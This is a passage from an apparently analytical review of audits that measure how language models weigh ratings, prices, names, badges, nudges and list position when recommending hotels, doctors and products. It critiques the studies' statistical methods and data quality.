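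Whether ratings matter more to people than the number of reviews depends on the levels being compared, just as importance shares do. The main benchmark, a 2018 meta-analysis by Yang Yang and colleagues, found an elasticity of hotel performance of 0.888 for the average rating and 0.055 for the number of reviews, so a 1% change in the rating has a much larger effect. But the audit raised the rating by only 21%, from 3.9 to 4.7, and multiplied the number of reviews by 47. If the elasticities held over such wide ranges, the better rating would improve a hotel's performance by about 18% and the extra reviews by about 24%. In the audit, the extra reviews had only about a quarter of the effect of the better rating, so by that standard the models respond much less to the number of reviews than the human market does. However, extrapolating an elasticity over a 47-fold increase is unreliable, so these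 estimates deserve little confidence.

The claim about management response rests on a 2017 study by Davide Proserpio and Georgios Zervas, who found that hotels' ratings improved after they began responding to reviews. The audit is compatible with that finding because it held the rating fixed and tested only whether mentioning responses helps, which leaves out any benefit that comes through better ratings. A manager who stopped answering reviews because of the audit could lose recommendations if the hotel's rating fell.

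The evidence that models overweight eco-certification is somewhat stronger. A 2023 conjoint study by Guy Assaker and Peter O'Connor found that human travellers ranked green certification below price and ratings, with a modest premium mainly among those who care about the environment. The models' pooled weight on certification is partly due to the design of the experiment with the models, in which one traveller in three said that sustainability mattered. But for the business traveller, the label had about as much effect as an increase from 45 reviews to 2,100, which still seems high.

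Baig and colleagues suggest a much better test, which is to show people the same listings and estimate the effects in the same way. That would make the sizes of the effects comparable, as well as their order.

### Doctors

Each doctor's listing gave a patient rating, the number and age of the reviews, the visit fee, the years in practice, and whether the practice responded to feedback, offered telehealth and belonged to a university hospital system. All the doctors were board-certified, accepting new patients and within 20 minutes of the user. The rating levels were the same as in the hotel audit, and a top rating had almost the same effect.

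The fee effect was 20 points when pooled across users, but it differed greatly between them. A top rating moved the picks 3.7 times as far as the $100 difference in fees for someone new in town and 3.4 times as far for a patient with a chronic condition, but less than half as far for an uninsured patient paying out of pocket. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with neutral text, the fee effect roughly halved, so the pooled figure depends heavily on their decision to make one user in three uninsured.

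Responding to feedback helped doctors by 2.1 points but did not help hotels. This could be because the models treat doctors and hotels differently, or because the two audits used different models. Comparing results for only the four models included in both audits would help separate these explanations.

### Names that signal gender and ethnicity

Gillani and Baig signalled gender and ethnicity through names, such as Dr. Priya Sharma, as résumé audits do. Besides the advantage for female names, South Asian names gained 2.9 points over White ones, Hispanic names 2.8 and Black names 1.3. East Asian names made no detectable difference. The advantages roughly add up, so a doctor with a Hispanic woman's name gained 5.7 points over one with a White man's name, which is sizeable given an average choice rate of 20%. Gender and ethnicity almost never appeared in the models' stated reasons.

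Bertrand and Mullainathan found the opposite among American employers, who called back applicants with typically white names more often. Gillani and Baig suggest that training meant to make models fair may have overcorrected. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the advantage for female names was close to zero in one of the seven models.

A planned check also failed. If the models responded only to the gender and ethnicity a name suggests, they would choose different names from the same group equally often, and they did not. This matters more than the similar failure for hotel names, which were only random labels, because the doctors' names are the signal being tested. Each combination of gender and ethnicity had only four first names and four surnames, so a model that favoured one of them for an unrelated reason, such as a famous doctor who shares it, would seem to favour the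 whole group.

The size of the test statistic suggests, very roughly, that names from the same group differ by about two percentage points. If each ethnic group is represented by eight distinct names, the particular names chosen could easily shift the gap between two groups by a point in either direction. The published confidence intervals don't include this source of error. The 1.3-point gap for Black names could therefore be due to which names were chosen. The gaps of almost 3 points for Hispanic and South Asian names are more likely to be real, but not certain. The gender effect is the most reliable of these results because it averages over about 20 names for each gender.

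Gillani and Baig also ran a small pilot with four more capable models from Anthropic's Claude family. Doctors with female names were again chosen more often, 22–24% of the time compared with 16–19% for male names. But East Asian names now had the highest rates, 31–36%, compared with 12–19% for White names and 9–13% for Black names. These are raw shares from the same 50 choice sets for all four models. If East Asian names happened to be assigned to doctors with good ratings and low fees, all four models would show the same pattern. Their agreement is therefore little extra evidence, and the researchers rightly kept the pilot out of their main results.

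### How good are the data?

The agreement between the two audits is weaker evidence than it looks because they share two authors, most of their design and four models, so a mistake in the common method could affect both. Gillani and Baig ran their analysis on simulated choices with known weights and checked that it recovered them, which makes a gross error in the calculations unlikely. A replication by an unconnected team would still be much stronger evidence than a third audit by the same team.

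Most of the models are also small or old. Six of the seven in the doctor audit have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The seventh, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024, and OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027. The researchers dropped an eighth candidate, DeepSeek-R1 7B, because it reached its output limit while still reasoning and never gave an answer. They treat this as a finding about whether such models can be audited, but a higher limit might well have solved the problem. The main doctor results therefore include no model built to reason at length before answering.

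The hotel audit has a more capable panel, but it is puzzling because three of its models were shut down, or due to be, before another was launched. Google shut down Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026. It offered Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental version, scheduled for shutdown in December 2025. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a week before the date on the paper, and Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* reports that export controls blocked it from the middle of that month. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists all four Claude models as active in late 2026, GPT-4o mini was still available, and anyone who has downloaded the four open-weight models can keep running them.

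So the companies' public services never offered all twelve models on the same date. The researchers may have collected the data over more than eight months, but the paper gives no collection dates. Some requests may instead have reached a different model from the one named. Google sometimes redirects an old name to a newer model, although according to its cloud documentation, requests for retired models typically return an error. Until the researchers explain this, the Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Pro results deserve little weight on their own. The main finding doesn't depend on them, since the other ten models also favoured high ratings and low prices.

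When the hotel audit repeated its questions, eight of the eleven models tested never varied their picks. This also raises doubt, because the stated temperature of 0.7 should have allowed some variation. A model with a 1% chance of departing from its usual pick in each reply would have about a 0.4% chance of never doing so in 540 replies. The three models that did vary were small ones running locally. In the doctor audit, every model varied at least a little, including GPT-4o mini, which the hotel audit did not test for consistency.

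One explanation is that the eight models had such clear preferences that randomness almost never changed their pick, which is possible when capable models compare only five short listings. Another is that a service between the researchers and the models stored the first answer and returned it again. If the five reasons given for the same hotel were worded identically, that would suggest stored answers, while different wording would suggest firm preferences. Stored answers would not bias the main estimates, which use each choice set once per model, but they would make the consistency figures meaningless. They could also have invalidated the comparison between temperatures if the service ignored that setting when it looked up an answer.

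The temperature settings are doubtful for another reason. Baig and colleagues report using 0.7 for every model in the main experiment, but Anthropic's API rejects any temperature other than the default for its models from Claude 4.7 onwards, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from the panel. The requests could have gone through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of rejecting it. The comparison between temperatures would then have tested nothing for these two models, and their perfect consistency would be harder to explain, because the default is more random than 0.7.

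The hotel audit also reports fewer answers than its design implies. Each model that completed every part should have answered 5,724 times. The doctor audit's total of 40,068 is exactly what seven such models would produce. In the hotel audit, eleven models completed every part and GPT-4o mini completed only the main experiment, which should make 65,988 calls, but the paper reports 61,459. It also reports 35,223 usable reasons from the main experiment instead of the expected 36,288, although it records no failed replies there. Gaps of this size could hardly create or remove an effect of 30 points, but they could matter for effects of one or two points if the missing answers were not a random sample.

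The raw replies could settle most of these questions. According to the hotel paper, they will be placed in a public repository, but its data statement says code and data are available only on request. Two of the paper's three authors work for Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that also supplied the computing. The paper discloses this, and it isn't obvious how the company would gain from any particular result.

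## What moves a shopping agent that reads a product page?

The hotel and doctor audits gave each model a short, tidy list of invented options. A shopping agent reads pages designed for people, which show familiar brands, photographs and promotional badges alongside the price and rating. Three projects came closer to those conditions by using real products. Most effects ran in the same direction as in the hotel audit, but the projects also found large differences between models, some of which depend on the task.

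### A mock store with real products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a simulated online store called ACES. It has eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, each with eight products copied from Amazon. The agent, a vision-language model that reads images as well as text, opens the store, takes a screenshot of the eight products in two rows of four, and picks one to buy. The researchers prompted the model to find a good product for a typical person and to explain its reasoning before choosing, whereas in the hotel audit the choice came first.

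The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. In every version they shuffled the products and multiplied each price by a random factor that was between 0.74 and 1.35 about two thirds of the time. They moved each rating by up to 80% of its distance from 5, so a product rated 4.5 could appear with a rating from 4.1 to 4.9. They also varied the number of reviews and randomly assigned three badges, with at most one per product: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the store) and a warning that only a few items remained.

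They then fitted a conditional logit, in which product *j* on page *i* has the utility

$$U_{ij} = \text{position} + \text{badges} + \beta_p \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_r\,\text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_n \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The last term is the random shock, and θⱼ is a constant for each product that absorbs the appeal of its brand, photograph and title. The price coefficient therefore comes from comparing the same toothpaste at different prices. This makes it possible to estimate the effect of price using real products, even though their reputations can't be randomized.

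For GPT-4.1, the rating coefficient is 8.3, so an extra 0.1 in the rating adds 0.83 to a product's utility and multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 2.3. That raises a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) to about 20% (odds of 2.3 to 9). The table shows the same calculation for the other coefficients. Allouah and colleagues report the results for the rating, "Overall Pick" and "Sponsored", and the rest are calculated from their estimates.

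| Change to a product that starts with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Scarcity badge | 9.3% (not significant) | 9.1% (not significant) | 7.3% |

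All three models preferred products with lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews. For a product with a small market share, a 1% higher price reduced sales by between 1.6% and 2.2%. Allouah and colleagues describe this price sensitivity as broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers.

The models differed most in how they treated the store's endorsement, even when its effect was measured relative to each model's own rating effect to adjust for differences in consistency. The "Overall Pick" badge was equivalent to a rating increase of 0.10 for GPT-4.1, 0.22 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect of eco-certification in the hotel audit varied in a similar way.

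Advertising could still increase a product's sales despite the penalty for the "Sponsored" badge. That penalty applies to a product in a fixed place on the page, but sellers buy advertisements largely to get a better place. All three models favoured the top row, so moving a product there could easily raise its chance of being chosen by more than the badge lowers it.

### The same products as a text feed

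Some stores may let agents read a data feed instead of a web page. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a text-only list that explicitly marked each badge as true or false for every product. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, the "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to 58% with Claude Sonnet 4, 56% with GPT-4.1 and 73% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Sponsored" badge lowered the same 10% chance to 5.4% with Claude and 1.8% with GPT-4.1, but had no significant effect with Gemini.

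Greater consistency may explain part of this change, since the model no longer has to read a screenshot, but it would raise all the coefficients in proportion. GPT-4.1's price and rating coefficients rose by about 40–50%, while its "Overall Pick" coefficient tripled and its "Sponsored" coefficient rose sevenfold. The text format therefore also changed the relative weight the model gave each attribute, possibly because a badge is a small graphic on a web page but is as prominent as the price in a data feed.

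### Tests with one right answer

The logit describes trade-offs but can't show whether a model chooses well, because reasonable shoppers can disagree about how much an extra review is worth. Allouah and colleagues also built pages with a single best choice. On some pages, the eight products were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. On others, the products differed only in price, which varied at random. The table shows how often each model missed the best product. A model that picked at random would miss it 87.5% of the time.

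| | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | Prices vary by about 30 cents | One product rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 8.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 17.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 12.6% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
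| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Newer models usually did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating four times as often as its predecessor. The researchers state that random variation in all the prices reduces errors further. But for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, small random variation produced more errors than a single 1% discount, perhaps because the model had to compare eight different prices. Some of these errors hardly matter, such as paying 30 cents too much for a washing machine.

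The models' explanations for their failures fell into three groups. Some described all the products as identical. Some noted the better product but gave no reason for picking another. Others dismissed the better offer, for example by calling a low price a display error or preferring the "standard" price. This classification relies on the models' own accounts, so it may not identify what caused the errors.

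These tests also show a limit of the logit. Its coefficients imply that, among eight products that are identical except that one is rated 0.1 higher, each of the three main models would pick that one less than 25% of the time. In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 picked it 71% of the time, GPT-4.1 85% and Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. The logit is so far off because its "random" shock represents everything the formula leaves out, rather than random noise in the model's decision. For example, the formula would miss that a model uses the rating only when two products have similar prices. When products are otherwise identical, most of these omitted factors disappear and a tiny advantage can settle the choice. The coefficients are therefore a fair summary of choices on pages where products differ in many ways, but they can't predict an agent's choice when two offers are nearly the same.

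### Which products would sell

To see what would happen if agents did all the shopping, Allouah and colleagues kept the original prices, ratings and descriptions and changed only the order of the products, 1,000 times per category. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Two stapler brands, Amazon Basics and Arrow, were never chosen.

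These market shares give a realistic picture of how much the models disagree, but they don't show why, because the eight products differ in everything at once. They probably also exaggerate how much agents would concentrate sales, because every simulated shopper made the same vague request, whereas real shoppers would mention a budget or a colour. A model update or a rewritten product title can also shift the shares substantially.

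Allouah and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025, and the new abstract gives more prominence to the finding that agents concentrate demand on a few products. A poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, who include the same five researchers, adds newer models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports effects in the same direction for price, rating, reviews, sponsorship and endorsement. It gives no coefficients, so it doesn't show whether the newer models weight endorsements more or less heavily than older ones did.

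### Two tabs in a web shop

The ACES agent never clicks on anything. It also doesn't read reviews, scroll, visit other pages or go back and forth between products, as Allouah and colleagues note in their slides on the project. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues tested agents that do some of this. Their system, ABxLab, intercepts web pages and alters them before the agent sees them. They used it on an existing test shop, where the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and could click, scroll and switch between them until it put one product in the cart. The agent received the text of the pages without the images, and wrote down its reasoning before each action.

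The researchers selected 50 pairs of products. The two products in each pair came from the same category, with ratings within 10 points out of 100 and prices within 50% of each other. The researchers could add one of ten short messages, which they call nudges, to one product in a pair. The nudges included a recommendation by experts, a claim that 50,000 customers had bought the product, a one-hour deadline and an offer of free shipping. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials.

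In these original pairs, the nudges were random but the prices and ratings were real. The better-rated product might also have had a better title or more features, so its advantage isn't necessarily due to the rating. Cherep and colleagues therefore added two experiments, one using new pairs with equal ratings and one using the same new pairs with their pages edited to make the prices equal too. The table shows their estimates in percentage points, averaged over the 17 models. An effect of 48 points means that one product is chosen about 74% of the time and the other 26%.

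| | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices | People, original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | +48 | | | +5 (not significant) |
| Lower price | +22 | +49 | −5 | +9 (not significant) |
| Nudge | +15 | +20 | +32 | +10 |

The −5 in the table can only refer to the product that was cheaper before the researchers made the prices equal. If cheaper products had won because of something else on their pages, they would have kept winning at equal prices. Their advantage disappeared, so the displayed price must have caused it. The rating effect is less certain because it has no similar check.

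The effect of a nudge roughly doubled once the ratings and prices were equal, and for GPT-5 it rose from 13 points to 53. On their page for the published version, Cherep and colleagues (2026) conclude that models follow simple, brittle heuristics. One such heuristic would be to compare ratings first, then prices, and consider anything else only to break a tie. The results fit that heuristic, but they also fit a model that adds up all the signals and chooses with little randomness. In both cases a minor signal determines the choice when the major ones are equal, as a 0.1 difference in rating did in ACES.

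### Are agents easier to influence than people?

Thirty people recruited online each made 50 choices from the original pairs. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension, often by a factor of three to ten or more. Most models did respond much more strongly to ratings and prices, but the claim is too broad for nudges. In the original pairs, nine of the 17 models had a smaller nudge effect than the human estimate of 9.9 points. The largest nudge effects come from pairs with equal ratings and prices, which the researchers did not show to people.

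A small average effect also doesn't prove that individual people ignore prices, since participants who took a higher price as a sign of quality may have offset those who preferred the cheaper product. A model run repeatedly at a low temperature varies much less in this way. The comparison shows that an agent's choices are easier to predict from price and rating than those of a mixed group of people. We would need many more choices per person to establish whether agents are more easily influenced than a typical individual.

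Responding to a nudge also isn't always a bias. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and free shipping save money, so it is sensible for a shopper to value them. A one-hour deadline is a better test of susceptibility to pressure, because it doesn't make the product any better. Two of the ten messages, a warning that a newer version exists and a notice that the sale is final, should discourage buyers. Because the messages differ so much, their average effect is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

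In *Visual Persuasion*, a 2026 paper that Cherep and colleagues summarize, the same group later used an image-editing model to make plausible changes to pictures and kept the changes that made vision-language models choose the pictured option more often. The edited images also influenced people.

### Real hotels and 29 models

*PriceBench*, a 2026 benchmark, also uses hotels and covers more models than the other projects. It draws on 179 real hotels in New York City, with one to five stars. Each task shows two or three of them as cards with ten attributes. Six of these, including price, review score and cancellation policy, get new values each time a hotel appears, while its name, stars, neighbourhood and chain stay the same. The models must answer with a single letter and can't reason first. Of the 29 models, one gave no usable answers and five small ones nearly always picked the same position,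 so the analysis of preferences covers 23.

In one task, the models chose between a three-star hotel at $148 with a review score of 8.0 out of 10 and a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 took the cheaper hotel, while Phi-4 Mini and DeepSeek-R1 7B took the more expensive one. Across all pairs, among models with a clear price response, the price coefficient ranged from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. If two hotels were the same except that one cost 10% less, GPT-5.4 would pick the cheaper one about 68% of the time and the Qwen model about 51%.

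That gap depends partly on the format. With three hotels instead of two, GPT-5.4's coefficient shrank to −4.91 and the Qwen model's grew to −2.20, so the ratio between them fell from about 18 to just over 2. The ranking of the models barely changed, so it is more reliable than the size of the differences.

*PriceBench* also plots each model's response to price against its response to review scores and calls the result a personality map. Ten models respond strongly to both, ten respond weakly to both, and only two fit neither group. *PriceBench* acknowledges that larger coefficients partly reflect more decisive choices, so this pattern doesn't show that the models' priorities differ. But relative to price, Phi-4 Mini gives review scores roughly 15 times as much weight as Gemma2 9B does, so at least some models do have different priorities.

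The evidence on brands is weaker. After adjusting for price, stars, review score and several other features, 11 of the 23 models preferred all five hotel chains to independent hotels. GPT-5.4 strongly preferred Wyndham, with a coefficient of 2.17. But the Wyndham group contains only five hotels, one of them a Best Western, which belongs to a different company. *PriceBench* warns that a single well-located hotel could account for the result. Models from the same developer were no more alike in their brand preferences than models from different developers.

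### What real products add and take away

Real products can reveal preferences that invented ones can't trigger. Baig and colleagues described a hotel only as part of "a major international chain" and found a small penalty for chain membership. *PriceBench* named the chains, and many models preferred them. A name like Hilton might evoke what a model has read about that chain, whereas the generic phrase conveys little. The results could also differ because chain hotels in New York have better locations or amenities than the independent ones in the sample. Separating these explanations would require attaching different names to the same hotel.

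ACES estimates a separate constant for each product, so lasting differences between products don't distort its estimates. *PriceBench* has no such constants, and it draws each hotel's price from a range based on that hotel's real prices, so very low prices appear only at cheap hotels. Several models slightly preferred the second-lowest tenth of prices to the lowest, which *PriceBench* interprets as suspicion of bargains. The cause may instead be something else about the hotels that charge so little. *PriceBench* suggests adding a constant for each hotel. Its standard errors also treat repeated showings of the same pair as independent, so they are probably too small.

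Keeping pages realistic also narrows the range of values a study can test. ACES never lowers a 4.5 rating below 4.1, and ABxLab pairs only products with similar ratings and prices. This matches how people shop, since few compare a $200 television with a $5,000 one. But as a result, neither study shows how an agent treats a badly rated product, and their effects can't be ranked against those of the hotel audit, which used different ranges. Real pages are better for finding out which signals matter in practice, but measuring a signal's effect over a wide range is easier with synthetic cards.

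### What recurs and what depends on the model

The preference for low prices and high ratings appears in every design, whether the products are invented or real, with or without images, and with two options or eight. It holds for nearly all the larger models. Four separate teams found it, so a flaw in one team's method is unlikely to explain it. Endorsements also make a product more likely to be chosen in both the ACES store and its text feed. The evidence for the "Sponsored" penalty is weaker because it comes from a single project, and the penalty was not significant for Gemini in the text feed.

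How a shopping agent weighs price, ratings and badges, and which brands it prefers, depends on the model and can depend just as much on the task. In ABxLab, GPT-4.1 Nano hardly responded to price, rating or nudges, and almost always bought the product it had viewed first. In *PriceBench*, it was one of the ten models that responded strongly to both price and review scores. Comparing two product cards in one prompt, as in *PriceBench*, is easier than operating a browser with two tabs, as in ABxLab, where a small model may have bought the first product without looking properly at the second. Auditors who used only one of these tasks would have concluded either that GPT-4.1 Nano compares products carefully or that it ignores their merits.

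## How much does a listing's position matter?

The audits list hotels in random order, so a hotel's position carries no information about its quality. Any effect of position on the recommendation is therefore a distortion, whatever the traveller's priorities. With other signals, whether a model gives them too much weight is often a matter of taste. Some travellers would welcome a strong preference for eco-certified hotels, and nobody can say exactly how much 2,000 extra reviews should count.

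Outside an experiment, order often carries information, because search engines and booking sites try to put the best results first. A model may have learned to treat an early position as weak evidence of quality, which would be sensible for many real lists but misleading for a shuffled one. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), a study in which people and language models chose songs, suggests a way to check. When the order was random, most of the models showed little position bias, and people showed more. When the most popular songs came first, a preference for popular songs looked the same as a preference for early ones. Listing the least popular songs first would separate the two. An auditor could similarly tell a model that a list of hotels runs from worst to best. If being listed first then made a hotel less likely to be chosen, the model would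 be using order as information. The hotel and doctor audits did not try this.

### Lists of hotels and doctors

The table shows the pooled position effects in both audits, in percentage points, and the choice rates they imply when the average is 20%.

| Slot | Hotels: effect relative to slot 1 | Hotels: choice rate | Doctors: effect relative to slot 1 | Doctors: choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
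| 1 | | 22.3% | | 21.8% |
| 2 | −2.1 | 20.3% | +0.7 (not significant) | 22.5% |
| 3 | −2.4 | 20.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 21.6% |
| 4 | −3.6 | 18.8% | −3.3 | 18.5% |
| 5 | −3.7 | 18.7% | −6.2 | 15.7% |

Among hotels, the first slot has a small advantage, which Baig and colleagues value at about $12 a night. Pooled across twelve models, the first hotel was picked 2.9 percentage points more often than the average of the other four. Most of that advantage seems to come from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a first-slot advantage of about 26 points. If it picked the other four hotels equally often, it picked the first about 41% of the time and each of the others about 15%. Gemini alone adds about 2.2 points to the pooled figure, so the other eleven models average less than 1 point.

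Baig and colleagues describe most of the models as nearly neutral about position. That is fair, but with 3,024 choice sets, the audit could reliably detect a first-slot advantage in a single model only if it was about 2.9 points or more. Some of the "neutral" models may have a small position effect that the audit missed.

In the doctor audit, by contrast, doctors in the first three slots were chosen about equally often, and only those in the last two were chosen less. One possible reason is that the models were mostly small and may handle the end of a long prompt less well, but Gillani and Baig did not test this. The gap between the best and worst slots, 6.8 points, is more than twice the effect of a female name or of any ethnic group's names. *Fragile Preferences* (2025), a study of order effects in language models, also found position biases were typically stronger than gender biases.

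### Eight products on a page

For the two rows of four products in the ACES store, Allouah and colleagues estimated one coefficient for the top row and one for each of the first three columns, with the bottom row and the fourth column as baselines. For GPT-4.1 the top row is worth 1.045 and the first column 1.122, while the second and third columns are worth almost nothing (0.019 and −0.013). If all eight products are otherwise the same, only these numbers matter, and the chance of picking the top-left product is

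$$\frac{e^{1.045+1.122}}{(e^{1.045}+1)\,(e^{1.122}+e^{0.019}+e^{-0.013}+1)} = \frac{8.73}{23.36} \approx 37\%.$$

The bottom-right product has a utility of 0, so its chance is 1/23.36, or about 4%. Without position effects, each product would have a chance of 12.5%. The same calculation for all three models gives these percentages:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
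| Claude Sonnet 4, top row | 11 | 27 | 23 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom row | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1, top row | 37 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1, bottom row | 13 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row | 13 | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom row | 9 | 6 | 14 | 12 |

All three models favour the top row, but their column preferences differ. GPT-4.1 picks the product in the top-left corner far more often than one in any other position, while Claude picks it less often than it would at random. Claude and Gemini both avoid the first column, which is hard to explain if models have simply learned that better results come first, although that could explain the preference for the top row.

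The position effects would probably be larger than in the table if the products really were identical. Similarly, a rating advantage of 0.1 decided far more choices between otherwise identical products than the logit implied.

Developers can also change a model's position preferences by updating it. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, with a top-row coefficient of −0.07, while the official release favoured the top row, at 0.59. In the main experiment, the released model's coefficient rose from 0.34 in early August 2025 to 0.66 in late September, although its name had not changed. The coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed over the same period.

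Position still mattered when the models saw a plain data list instead of the web page, so misread screenshots can't be the whole cause. The coefficients imply that, with identical products, Claude would pick the first product in the list 30% of the time and the last 4% of the time. GPT-4.1 would pick the first 27% of the time and the last 9%. Gemini would pick the third most often, about 22% of the time, but its estimates are less precise because it saw only a fifth as many lists. Relative to the rating coefficient, the gap between the best and worst positions was about half as large as on the web page for Claude, and less than half as large for GPT-4.1.

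### How averages hide position effects

Column position affects each model's choices, but averaging across models hides most of the effect because opposite preferences cancel out. With identical products, GPT-4.1 would pick from the first column 51% of the time, Gemini 22% and Claude 15%. Averaged over the three models, the four columns get 29%, 22%, 27% and 22% of the picks.

Balancing the order can hide an even stronger bias within one model. Suppose an auditor shows a model two products, calls one of them a best-seller, and puts it first in half of the trials. A model that always picks the first product will pick the best-seller half the time. So will a model that chooses based on the rest of the descriptions and isn't affected by the best-seller label or the order. To tell them apart, the auditor has to split the trials by position. The first model picks the best-seller in every trial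 where it is listed first and in none of the others, while the second picks it half the time in each group.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines, with a persuasive sentence added to one description. Llama-3.1-8B took the first product in about 97% of trials. As a result, it picked the product with the added sentence only 50–57% of the time for seven of the eight sentences in the main comparison, which could be mistaken for near immunity to persuasion. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, took the first product in 56% of trials overall and in about 65% when the added sentence had little effect. When the researchers showed the products as images, the bias toward the first option became so strong that they couldn't measure the effect of a better picture.

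In a hotel audit, a model that always chose the first listing would have an AMCE of zero for every signal and a first-slot advantage of 100 points. Readers would see this in the regression's position columns, but only if the researchers report them separately for each model.

### Does position only settle ties?

A model's preference for the first option does the user little harm if it affects the choice only when the options are equally good. If two pairs of headphones are identical, the buyer loses nothing when the model picks the first, but the seller of the second loses a sale.

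For some models, position does little more than break ties. When Buecheler and colleagues showed two identical products at the same price, every model almost always chose the first. But when one cost 2% more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one only 2% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B and Amazon's Nova Micro still chose the more expensive one over 40% of the time when it cost 80% more, largely because of where it appeared. Jev, a model that returns a choice directly instead of writing text, also chose the first product whenever the two were tied, so this preference isn't limited to models that generate text.

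*Fragile Preferences* draws the same distinction and confirms that order can lead models to choose strictly worse options. Newer models may do this less. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) changed the position of the options in tasks with right answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 percentage points in one task, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 95% to 94% in another. These two results are weak evidence of a trend because they come from different tasks.

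### Slot or label?

If the options are always labeled A to E down the page, a preference for the first slot looks the same as a preference for the letter A. The main hotel and doctor experiments avoid this problem because the model answers with a name. The ACES data list still has it because the model returns the product's number, so a preference for the number 1 would look like a preference for first place.

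The hotel and doctor audits each included a side experiment of 297 choice sets per model in which letters were assigned to slots at random, so A was as likely to appear at the bottom as at the top. The researchers planned to use token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to each letter as it starts its answer, because they also show how close the other letters came to being picked. No model in the hotel audit returned usable probabilities, and Baig and colleagues report no estimate. They could still have used the final picks to separate the effect of the letter from that of the slot, though less precisely, because the lettering was random.

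GPT-4o mini did return probabilities in the doctor audit. The letter E lowered a doctor's chance of being chosen by 7.3 percentage points compared with A, and the third slot raised it by 8.0 points compared with the first. The other six estimates were not significant. These two are weak evidence, since their standard errors exceed 3 points and neither would remain significant after correcting for eight comparisons. The effect of the letter E also can't explain why doctors in slots four and five were chosen less often in the main experiment, which had no letters.

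### Telling the model to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues added an instruction not to be influenced by a product's position. In another version, they also told the model that the user was price-sensitive. The table shows the share of picks that would come from the top row of the page if all the products were identical, calculated from the study's coefficients. If the row had no effect, the share would be 50%.

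| | Standard prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told that the user is price-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 60% | 45% |

The instruction alone had little effect. Allouah and colleagues report a significant change only for Gemini, but Claude's top-row coefficient also fell by more than three standard errors, so the instruction probably affected Claude slightly too. In the data list, the instruction reduced the coefficient for first place from 1.08 to 0.74 for GPT-4.1, but only from 2.01 to 1.95 for Claude.

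Mentioning that the user was price-sensitive helped more, even though that sentence has nothing to do with position. GPT-4.1's first-place advantage in the data list disappeared, and Claude's coefficient fell to 1.15. When the user has a clear priority, the model probably faces fewer close calls that position could decide. The doctor audit fits this explanation, since the first slot had a measurable advantage for two of the patients but not for the one who was uninsured and paying out of pocket. Users who say what matters most to them may therefore be somewhat less affected by position.

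### Changing how the model sees the list

Other remedies change the procedure instead of the instructions. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to rank 10, 20 or 30 films or books for a user, and then to rank the same items again with the list reversed. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau,

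$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

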